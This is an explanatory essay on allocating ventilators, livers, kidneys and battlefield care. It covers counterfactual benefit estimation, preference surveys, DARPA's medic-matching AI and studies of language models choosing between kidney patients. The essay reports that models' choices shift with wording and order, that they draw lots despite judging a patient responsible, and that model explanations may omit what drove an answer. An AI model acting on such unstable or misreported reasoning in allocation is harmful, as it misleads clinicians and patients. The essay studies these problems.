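Benefit is the difference that treatment makes to a particular patient. Hospital records never contain this difference, because each patient either gets the ventilator or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Comparing treated with untreated patients can mislead, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients like Karl as he was on Monday and 100 like Jana, and its doctors mostly ventilated the sicker ones.

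| | With a ventilator | Survived | Without a ventilator | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients like Karl | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Patients like Jana | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All patients | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 66 (66%) |

The ventilator helps both kinds of patient, yet the totals make it look harmful. Statisticians can correct for this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition. Only 20 of the 100 patients like Jana got a ventilator, so each of those 20 counts as five people. Of the 100 patients like Karl, 80 got one, so each counts as 1.25. With these weights, 140 of the 200 patients would have survived if all had been ventilated. The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 90 survivors if none had been. Ventilating everyone would therefore save 50 more lives, an average gain in survival of 25 percentage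 points.

Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, apply this idea to patients waiting for a liver. They mention intensive-care beds during Covid as another example of the problem. A waiting list is harder to analyse than the table above, because patients' health changes while they wait, livers arrive on unpredictable dates, and some livers are better than others. The researchers define a patient's benefit from a particular liver on the day it arrives:

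benefit = ∫₀ᴸ S₁(u) du − ∫₀ᴸ S₀(u) du

S₁(u) is the probability that the patient is still alive after time u if they receive this liver today. S₀(u) is the same probability if they never receive one. Each integral is the area under a survival curve, which equals the expected time alive before the limit L. The researchers set L at three years, even shorter than the British score's five. They then estimate the two curves from past records:

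1. They take snapshots of the waiting list on evenly spaced dates between 2007 and 2018. At each snapshot they restart the clock for everyone eligible and note their current health.
2. For survival without a transplant, they follow each patient but stop counting if the patient gets a liver. Sicker patients tend to leave the group this way, so similar patients who remain untreated count for more.
3. For survival with a transplant, they use the patients who received a liver at a snapshot. Those who had been unlikely to get that liver count for more.
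4. They fit survival models to the weighted records. The model for survival after a transplant includes facts about the donor, such as age, because the quality of the liver matters.
5. They put the two curves into the formula above for each patient and each available liver.

In 200 simulations of 2,500 patients each, where the true benefit was known, this method estimated it more accurately than two simpler ones. The researchers then applied it to 9,868 patients with cirrhosis from Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries. Some patients with MELD scores between 20 and 30 seemed likely to benefit more from a transplant than others with scores between 30 and 40. By the model's estimate, choosing patients by benefit instead of MELD would have gained an average of 0.46 years of life per liver over the next three years. The model was fitted to these same patients' records,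 so the estimate still needs to be tested on new patients.

The method also depends on assumptions that may not hold in intensive care. The records must include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the patient's survival. If doctors withheld ventilators from patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, the weights cannot correct for it. Even the liver records lacked sodium and albumin, which the American score uses. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of being treated. If no hospital ever ventilated patients in the condition Karl was in on Wednesday, the records contain no similar treated patients whose outcomes could be given more weight.

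### When a prediction makes itself true

If a hospital withholds treatment because a program predicts that a patient will die, it can cause that death. When Raschke and colleagues tested C-TIME, it gave 486 patients at least a 75 per cent risk of dying. All of them had been on ventilators, and 87 survived. If doctors had refused ventilators to everyone at or above that level, most of the 87 would probably have died too. Later records would show almost no survivors among such patients, which would make the refusals look justified. A program retrained on those records would predict an even higher risk of death for similar patients. Its AUC, a standard measure of performance, could also rise because the refusals had made its predictions come true.

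Milder versions of this problem can affect existing data. Raschke and colleagues count patients as dead if doctors removed their breathing tube and discharged them to a hospice, and Hermsen and colleagues also count hospice transfers as deaths. Such patients usually die soon, but some of these decisions probably reflected an earlier belief that treatment was hopeless. Miller and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only patients with no limits on their treatment, and the racial difference remained.

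The best way to test a triage rule is to use records from hospitals that had enough equipment, because doctors there also treated patients whom the rule would reject. None of the hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied ran out of ventilators. In the data of Miller and colleagues, about half of the patients with SOFA scores of 12 or more survived, although the triage rules of Pennsylvania and New York would have put them last.

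*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff et al., 2006) reviewed observational studies and found that doctors distinguished survivors from non-survivors better than scoring systems did on the first day of intensive care. Doctors can use details that a score omits, such as how a patient looks and responds. But a doctor who expects a patient to die may also recommend stopping treatment, which can make the prediction come true and seem more accurate than it was.

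Newer formulas have improved on the old scores, but that does not show that they are better than doctors. Hermsen and colleagues compared their formula with SOFA, and Prosepe and colleagues compared theirs with MELD, but neither team asked doctors to judge the same patients. Hermsen and colleagues think more complex machine-learning models may predict death more accurately than their formula. In 2025 they knew of none that had been used to allocate life support, and they doubted that public health agencies would adopt one before people understood and trusted such models better. A fair comparison would collect predictions from doctors and a program at the same moment, before anyone had decided on treatment. To test which chooses patients better, and not just which predicts death better, it would also have to estimate how much each patient gained from treatment.

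### Should a program predict drinking?

Survival after a transplant depends partly on what the patient does. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) call a return to drinking the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant. They imagine two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver. One has an unusually aggressive immune system, and the other is likely to skip the drugs that prevent rejection. They argue that if a program may give the first patient lower priority, it may do the same to the second, because the expected loss is equal.

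An AI model that predicts harmful drinking after a liver transplant reached an AUC of 0.69 on new patients. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues put MELD's AUC for predicting deaths on the waiting list at about 0.7, so it is hard to reject the drinking model just because behaviour is difficult to predict. But 18 per cent of the patients it flagged did not return to harmful drinking. If a program had moved those patients down the list, some might have died because of a wrong prediction, and nobody could have shown that it was wrong.

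Lower priority can also look like punishment in advance. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues concede that it is hard to hold people responsible for something they have not yet done, especially if they die before they can choose otherwise. They defend lower priority as a way to get the most benefit from scarce livers, and point out that doctors already predict behaviour when they prescribe opioids or assess psychiatric patients. Those predictions are often meant to protect the patient as well as others, but lower priority for a liver helps only other people.

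Transplant teams already make some of these predictions. Under British guidelines, they should select patients who are likely to attend follow-up care and unlikely to return to damaging drinking. The British liver score also includes hepatitis C, which can be a partial proxy for injecting drugs. An explicit prediction would at least be easier to check than a doctor's impression or a hidden proxy.

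Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also surveyed 172 British adults. About three quarters would give priority to patients who were less likely to drink or more likely to take their medication, but fewer than a quarter would consider future crime or contributions to society. In a separate question, 92 per cent accepted giving a patient lower priority because of a predicted immune reaction, and 70 per cent because the patient was predicted not to take their medication. These answers were about predictions that were right 90 per cent of the time, so support might be lower for a less accurate model.

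Hospitals can also respond differently to behaviour than to an immune reaction. Doctors can treat addiction and help a patient who forgets pills or cannot afford them. A prediction that someone will drink again assumes they will get the same support as past patients. If better support would prevent the relapse, giving the patient lower priority treats as fixed a problem that the hospital could help solve.

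## Can a machine be taught to choose as people would?

Even a perfect forecast of who will benefit does not settle how to weigh a young patient's claim against an older one's, or whether to consider past drinking. Committees usually decide such questions by discussion. Some computer scientists have instead tried to infer the answers from ordinary people's choices between patients, and an American military research programme has tried to copy the judgement of individual medics.

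### Turning choices into weights

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is about kidney exchanges, in which patients swap donors. Each patient has a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is not a medical match. In an invented example, Lena has blood type A and her brother, who would donate to her, has type B. Milo and Nadia both have type B, and each has a donor with type A. Lena can swap with either Milo or Nadia, so two people get a kidney and the third goes without. A program that only maximizes the number of transplants chooses between Milo and Nadia arbitrarily.

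The researchers wanted to use public opinion to choose between kidney patients. They first asked 100 people, recruited online, which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider or ignore. Age came up most often, with 80 answers for using it and 10 against, though the question had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour came second and general health third. Another 289 people then saw every possible pairing of eight fictional patients and chose who should get the kidney in each pair.

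A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of someone choosing patient A over patient B is

A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

Suppose 100 people compare each pair among three patients. Sixty-three choose A over B, 72 choose A over C, and 58 choose B over C. If A's score is 1, the first result alone would make B's score 37 ÷ 63, or 0.59, and the second would make C's 28 ÷ 72, or 0.39. But those scores imply that 60 people would choose B over C, not 58. The model therefore uses the scores that best fit all three results, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, which predict counts of 64, 71 and 59.

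The real survey gave these scores:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
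| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

A score measures how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much more they think that patient's life matters. If everybody slightly preferred the first patient to the second, the gap between the two patients' scores would be enormous. The seven lower scores add up to only 0.48, less than the top score, so a program that maximised the total would save one patient of the top type rather than one patient of each of the other seven types. Nobody in the survey had endorsed that, because no question involved a choice between different numbers of patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

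Even when the scores only break ties, they can considerably change a patient's chance of a match. In simulations of a kidney exchange over five years, the program found matches for about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores. All eight types of patient had about the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, the highest-scoring type got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest. The scores mostly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

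A ranked list of the eight types would have worked about as well as the exact scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. They call the project a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights on real patients. The project also leaves open whether a majority's preferences should set such a rule at all.

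### People who would rather not choose

Everyone in that survey had to pick a patient. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 62 people 15 choices between kidney patients and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. They flipped the coin about 30 per cent of the time. Another 60 people had to choose, and 83 per cent of their answers favoured the more popular patient. Counting each coin flip in the first group as half a vote for each patient, which is what random picking would produce on average, gives 77 per cent. The difference is too large to put down to chance, which suggests that undecided people do not pick at random when forced to choose.

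Forcing people to choose can turn a weak reason into a firm ranking. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when they could have one. If 90 out of 100 people choose the lighter drinker when forced to, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the heavier drinker a score of 0.11 against the lighter drinker's 1. The program would then always rank the heavier drinker second because of one extra drink a week, a difference most people may have thought too trivial to count.

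If survey participants can choose to flip a coin between two patients, a programmer still has to work out why they chose it. Researchers often assume that people are undecided when two patients seem almost equal. In a second, larger survey, that explanation fitted some participants, but others behaved as if they flipped when both patients had a strong claim. The reason matters because a lottery might suit someone who thinks two claims are equal, but someone who feels unqualified to judge may want a doctor to decide.

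### Answers that change

Researchers who ask each survey question once also assume that people would give the same answer next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by repeating six choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repeats harder to notice.

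In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. On three easy choices, they gave their own most common answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On three choices that divided the group, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Someone answering at random would have done so around 60 per cent of the time, so these people did have real preferences, but only five of the 52 answered all six choices the same way every time.

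People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. On the divisive choices, they took longer over the answers that went against their usual one. They also changed their minds more when the two patients scored about the same under the weights inferred from their other answers.

A program with fixed weights treats a close call just like an easy one. A person who slightly favours one type of patient might choose that type 11 times out of 20, whereas the program chooses it 20 times out of 20. Patients of the other type lose the 9 in 20 chance they would have had with the person whom the program is supposed to copy. Errors on close calls therefore matter to these patients, even if the person saw little to choose between the two types.

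Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' choices for every possible pair of patients. Two simple models of the same person agreed on 83 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement came from having only 60 answers per session, since models of an artificial chooser that always followed one rule agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

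### The same choice for different reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public as they chose between kidney patients. Most said weighing up the facts described their method well, but none of the usual programs would have weighed them quite as they did. Half used thresholds or treated a fact as more important in one range than another. Some looked for the one fact that mattered most and ignored the rest, while others awarded points. Four changed their minds about which facts were relevant while explaining their reasons.

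A threshold in a person's preferences can mislead a program. Omar, an invented participant, thinks that having children should count as much as five extra years of life, no matter how many children there are. Paula has one child and would gain 12 years from a kidney. Quentin has three and would gain ten. Omar chooses Paula. A program trained on his choices between childless patients and parents of one child may count each child as five years. It then gives Paula 12 + 5 = 17 points and Quentin 10 + 15 = 25, and chooses Quentin.

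Some of those interviewed saw drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after a new kidney, and others saw it as something the patient should be held responsible for. Both groups would rank a heavy drinker low, so a program trained only on their choices would treat the two groups alike. But if the patient had been sober for five years, the first group would have a reason to change their ranking and the second might not.

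Better models can capture some of how people make these choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first learns how a person treats each fact about a patient, including any thresholds, and then combines the results. In one participant's model, extra years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependants. A model with fixed weights missed this but still predicted 76 per cent of that person's choices, compared with 78 per cent for the new model. Across two groups totalling 55 people, the new model predicted about 90 per cent of choices and the fixed-weight model 89 to 90 per cent.

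These results make it hard to justify the more complicated model by accuracy alone. Its main advantage is that people can inspect the rule it has learned and check that it is the one they meant to use. It may also do better with unusual patients, such as a parent of six, for whom a misunderstood threshold would matter more.

Some people want a program to reason as they do, as well as reach the same conclusions. "They don't think like me," one of the 20 people interviewed said of AI systems. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 150 Americans chose among three equally accurate kinds of AI. One could not explain itself, one gave accurate explanations but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A clear majority preferred the third in five of 16 areas,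 including medical allocation. The descriptions probably influenced the result, since few people would turn down a system described as thoughtful and informed for one described as "foreign".

The people interviewed about kidneys were also cautious about letting a program make the final decision. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used carefully and with a good deal of human oversight. One hoped that a computer would do "the cold math" so that the person following it wouldn't have to feel guilty, while others feared that same loss of feeling.

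### Asking about results instead of patients

All these surveys ask who should get a particular organ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, think this is the wrong question, because people have a clearer idea of what they want a transplant system to achieve than of which ranking would achieve it. They point out that the American network used a similar method to inform its lung score, asking people to compare the importance of patient attributes two at a time.

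Their own survey, about allocating donor hearts, asks people to compare the results of whole systems, such as one with fewer deaths on the waiting list and another with longer survival after transplant. Each answer rules out some of the weights a person might give to these results, and a program picks the next question to narrow down the rest. About 40 questions per person were enough. A second program then searches for the allocation rule that best serves everyone's combined weights. Judged by those weights, the current American rules achieve 66 per cent of what a planner with perfect hindsight could, and the new rule achieves 95 per cent. The comparison favours the new rule because the researchers designed it to maximise the measure they used to judge it.

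Zilberstein and colleagues also asked language models to predict participants' further choices from their previous answers and written explanations. None did better than the simple weights. Fixed weights may therefore suit comparisons between whole systems better than comparisons between patients, where people use thresholds and exceptions.

But someone shown only the total deaths under each system might choose the one with the fewest without realising that it puts one group of patients last. In the earlier ventilator example, the rule that saved the most lives saved no long-stay patients. A survey could also show participants each group's chances, though it would then need more questions.

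People who know how the survey will be used may also answer tactically. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that methods for combining preferences are notoriously easy to manipulate. For instance, a surgeon whose hospital is far from most donors could claim to care less about distance than they do.

### Copying one medic

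Surveys like these combine many people's views into one rule. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, starts instead from the differences between decision-makers. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) said that two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation, often with "no single right answer". The programme first studied battlefield triage, where a medic may have more casualties than they can treat. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Matt Turek of DARPA (2024) explains that the agency wants to know whether people will delegate hard decisions to a system that shares their values and habits.

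The simplest way to tune a language model is to describe the desired values in its instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) did this for triage, using attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (treating people according to what they deserve). *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for comparing such systems, gives an example with two casualties, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. When the instructions called for high moral desert, the model treated the person who had tried to stop the thief first, which it had not done without those instructions.

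Instructions work less well when they ask a model to give something less weight. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrected and enlarged the set of triage cases, which had contained frequent errors. With plain instructions, the 2024 model GPT-4o chose correctly in 88 per cent of cases that called for a high level of an attribute, but in only 22 per cent of those that called for a low level. The second figure rose to 68 per cent when the model had to set out and weigh the relevant facts before choosing. Newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that a model can keep its own leanings even when instructed to drop them.

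Kitware, a company that worked on In the Moment, therefore stopped asking the language model to choose. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe the method:

1. Researchers express a person's values as a target, with a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute.
2. The language model reads the case, a definition of one attribute and five similar examples with their scores.
3. It writes down its reasoning and scores every option on that attribute. The program can repeat this several times and average the scores.
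4. After doing the same for the other attributes, the program calculates how far each option is from the target and selects the nearest.

Suppose that Sam, a soldier, drove recklessly and hit Rosa, a civilian, and that a medic from Sam's unit can treat only one of them at first. The system considers two attributes from the programme. "Merit focus" means giving priority according to moral responsibility for the situation, and "affiliation focus" means giving priority to one's own unit. For each option,

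distance = √[(merit score − merit target)² + (affiliation score − affiliation target)²]

The scores and targets here are invented. The first medic's targets are 0.7 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, and the second's are 0.3 and 0.8.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from first medic | Distance from second medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Rosa first | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.28** | 0.92 |
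| Treat Sam first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.78 | **0.14** |

The system treats Rosa first for one medic and Sam first for the other, though the language model scored the options only once. The model scores what each option expresses, and the choice comes from a formula that people wrote. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is harder to check whether treating Rosa first should score 0.9 for merit.

The calculation in this example also ignores how badly Sam and Rosa are hurt. Designers who want injuries to count must make them an attribute or handle them in a separate step. Because the program picks the option nearest the medic's targets, more of a good quality is not always better. If fairness were an attribute with a target of 0.5, an option that scored 0.9 would lose to one that scored 0.3.

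### What the medics preferred

The programme's evaluators reported their results in a presentation, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues). They analysed answers from 64 military medical staff, probably mostly combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The participants first answered triage questions that measured four attributes: merit, affiliation, concern for one's own safety, and willingness to leave current patients to search for others. Each participant then saw decisions by a system tuned to a profile close to their own, a system tuned to a very different profile, and an untuned baseline system.

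People trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the system matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the matching system or the baseline, they chose the matching one 85 per cent of the time.

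The two results are compatible, because someone who trusts one system only slightly more than another may still choose it every time. In the same way, a slight preference for one kidney patient can produce a very high score. The 85 per cent figure shows which system the medics preferred, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they preferred it.

It also leaves open whether medics would delegate to either machine. Turek defines trust as willingness to hand over a difficult decision, but a forced choice between two machines does not let a medic keep the decision. The kidney surveys found that people's answers can change when they have the option to decline. This matters because the programme's second phase aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. That phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. Its target was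 to raise the preference for matching systems over the baseline from 60 to 85 per cent, which it could reach even if most medics would rather decide for themselves.

A British trial has a related limitation. According to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, participants learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI, and researchers were still analysing the results. Concealing the AI may be a good way to test whether people trust its decisions, but it can't show whether they would knowingly delegate to it.

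Preferring a system does not make its decisions right. A medic with a bad habit may well prefer a machine that shares it. Affiliation focus is the clearest example, because a system that copies a medic who favours their own unit will favour that unit too. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to treat some wounded soldiers before others only for urgent medical reasons. Rosa had no say in whether the system should resemble Sam's medic, and the study did not measure whether patients would trust it.

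Measuring a medic's bias towards their own unit, which usually goes unrecorded, has the advantage of letting an army set the system's target for that bias to zero. But the system would then no longer match medics who have the bias, and matching them was supposed to earn their trust. The army would have to choose between a system that decides as its medics do and one that treats patients impartially.

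Tuning also means that similar patients may no longer get the same treatment whoever is on duty, which is one of the usual arguments for using a program. In the example, whether Rosa comes first depends on whose profile the system uses. That may be acceptable where experts reasonably disagree, since with human medics her priority would also depend on who was on duty. It is harder to defend when an army could apply the same rule to every casualty.

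In McVay and colleagues' virtual reality exercises, the measured attributes predicted the order in which people treated and evacuated casualties, so the profiles seem to capture part of how medics behave. Testing whether the systems choose well would need different evidence. Experts who disagree about the best choice can still agree that some choices are bad, such as leaving a patient to bleed to death while treating a minor wound. Evaluators could count how often the matching system, the baseline and the medics made such choices in the same cases.

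## Whom do language models choose when asked?

The medics' system in the last section used a language model only to score options, and a formula then made the choice. Researchers have also had general-purpose language models choose directly, by describing two patients who need the same kidney and asking who should get it. Doctors and patients already consult such models, so the answers could influence a decision even when a person makes it.

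### Fourteen pairs of patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 14 pairs of patients from the survey in which McElfresh and colleagues let people flip a coin. The patients differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependent children, and nine of the pairs differed in only one of these. They gave each model the whole set 60 times.

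When only age or only drinking differed, the models nearly always made the same choice as most people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. But Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred a patient with one child to an otherwise identical patient with two in 92 per cent of runs, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o favoured the larger family in such pairs but disagreed with most people when age or drinking differed as well. The models also disagreed with each other. Between a childless 18-year-old and a 32-year-old with two children, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent 97 per cent of the time.

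A second test used the eight types of patient that Freedman and colleagues had ranked from public choices. Every model agreed with people about the top two types and the bottom two. For the types in between, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, and many models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single fact regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models went by age, choosing a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission over a healthy 70-year-old who seldom drank, although the public ranked the 70-year-old higher. Llama 3.3 went by drinking just as rigidly.

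The models matched public opinion least where the public was divided. On choices that Boerstler and colleagues designed to split people, most models often picked the less popular patient. They gave more weight than people did to extra years of life and to the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

### The same answer every time

About 17 per cent of the human answers to the 14 pairs went against the human majority. Among the models, the share of answers that went against a model's own usual choice ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures measure how varied the answers were, not how far models agreed with people, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could disagree with nearly everyone about children and still give almost the same answer every time.

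Comparing one model, asked 60 times, with a crowd may seem unfair. Boerstler and colleagues found that a single person is also fairly consistent, so most of the human variation probably comes from differences between people. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly.

Newer models show the same uniformity on a wider range of medical dilemmas. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 cases to 25 doctors and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors chose the same option. When asked about each case ten times, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82 per cent of cases. It was no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors.

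Dickerson and colleagues also let the models "flip a coin", but they hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose this option most often, though much less often than people had. The researchers then offered other ways to avoid choosing a patient, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely used them.

### What further training changed

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, corrected some of this. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77 per cent of the choices, up from 58 per cent before fine-tuning. A decision tree, a far simpler program that uses a short series of questions about the patients, reached 78 per cent with the same data. Some of the remaining errors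 were unavoidable, because the models' input described the two patients but did not identify the person choosing between them.

The training also taught the models to flip coins, but often in different cases from people. More than 60 per cent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had. If people flip about 30 per cent of the time, a program that flipped at random in 30 per cent of cases would match them about as well.

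Showing a model examples without retraining it helped even less. When the researchers gave larger models 20 of one person's choices and asked them to predict the next 20, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 per cent. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was 82 per cent accurate.

### When a patient's habits caused the illness

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, seems to show the opposite fault. The researchers tested 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran seven of these with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering, for 19 configurations in total. The cases came from a survey that Lok Chan and colleagues published in 2024. Patient A has no harmful habits, while Patient B drinks heavily, smokes, takes drugs or eats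 badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure.

The first set of questions asked how responsible Patient B was, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

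In the second set, people and models chose who should get the kidney. Patient B had now given up the habit, was unlikely to return to it, and could expect to live as long as Patient A. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to Patient A, and 3 per cent gave it to Patient B. The models chose "decide randomly" about 83 per cent of the time. They also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide based on the habit, scoring 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

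The models agreed less with people about responsibility in this second set. They rated Patient B much less responsible for the kidney failure than people did, mainly because their average rating on the seven-point scale fell from 5.1 for patients who knew the risk to 2.1 for patients who had no easy way to find out, while people's ratings hardly changed. The contrast between the models' judgements and their decisions is therefore clearest when Patient B knew the risk. In those cases, the models rated Patient B about as responsible as people did, but still gave the kidney to Patient A well under half the time.

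Reasoning widened the gap modestly. It raised the models' ratings of responsibility for the illness and for missing the transplant, and the share of random draws from 82 to 88 per cent. The increase in random draws came mostly from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose Patient A in 33 per cent of cases without reasoning and 2 per cent with it, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 59 to 46 per cent. The other five rarely chose Patient A in either mode, so that share had little room to fall.

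Hosseini and colleagues also collected written reasoning from five configurations. In 97 per cent of the cases where a model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose a draw, the reasoning mentioned that responsibility and then cited fairness. This suggests the models had not overlooked the habit, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the choice, because a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer.

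### Why the two studies differ

People chose chance about equally often in both studies, while the models went from almost never to most of the time.

| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between patients | Age, drinking, children | One past habit |
| Life expectancy after transplant | Not given | Equal |
| Chance option | "Flip a coin", listed between the patients | "Decide randomly", listed last |
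| Models | From 2024 and 2025 | Mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
| People choosing chance | About 30% | About 29% |
| Models choosing chance | Rarely | About 83% |

The option's wording explains little about how often models chose it. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their question with five models, changing only that wording. The models chose "decide randomly" 79 per cent of the time, "leave it to chance" 78 per cent, "flip a coin" 74 per cent and "decline to choose" 59 per cent. Neither study tested whether the option's place in the list mattered.

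Hosseini and colleagues think the scenarios explain the difference. On their account, a model will choose between patients if it treats age or health as a proper reason to prefer one, but will draw lots when the patients differ only in blame. This can't fully explain the difference, because three of the 14 earlier pairs differed only in drinking, and the models usually chose the lighter drinker. But they might have had a medical reason, since a heavy drinker might damage the new kidney, whereas the models were told in the later study that both patients would do equally well. The older models also showed hints of drawing lots over blame. When the researchers asked about each pair in a separate conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so for one.

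The age of the models may matter too. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, so we can't tell whether the results differ because the models changed or because the question did. Testing the same old and new models on both sets of cases would help separate these explanations. Other recent work suggests that many models favor equal treatment. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models put justice ahead of other medical values, and they mostly treated justice as equal shares rather than more for those in greater need.

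### Sensitivity to wording

Some models changed their choices even when the facts stayed the same. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched patients in five of the 14 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched in six when the pairs came in a different order, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Nearly all the changes involved pairs with different numbers of children. In the test with eight types of patient, GPT-4o normally put drinking first, but it always chose the younger patient when it could not see its earlier answers. Similarly, when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question on its own, random draws fell from 83 to 64 per cent.

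Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, studied how language models respond to new information after giving a first answer. They told four models to focus on clinical considerations and asked how strongly they would recommend each of two patients for treatment. Both patients would gain about 20 years of healthy life if treatment worked. The chance of success was 85 per cent for the first patient and 82.5 per cent for the second, so their expected gains were 17 and 16.5 years. The researchers then added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds and asked again.

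All four models became more likely to recommend the second patient when told that this patient was someone's main carer or came from a lower-income background. Loaded wording could strengthen the effect. When the researchers contrasted a "privileged" patient with a "disadvantaged" one, GPT-5 mini switched to the second patient almost every time. The models were less likely to change their recommendation when the difference in expected benefit was larger, and adding irrelevant sentences had no clear effect.

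Whether a model could see its first answer also made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 32 combinations of model and background fact. Gibson and colleagues suggest that models give weight to a new sentence because repeating the question with it added implies that it should matter. A person might do the same. But hospital records change constantly, and a program that rereads them after each update could raise or lower a patient's priority because of a social worker's note.

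### Race, sex and income

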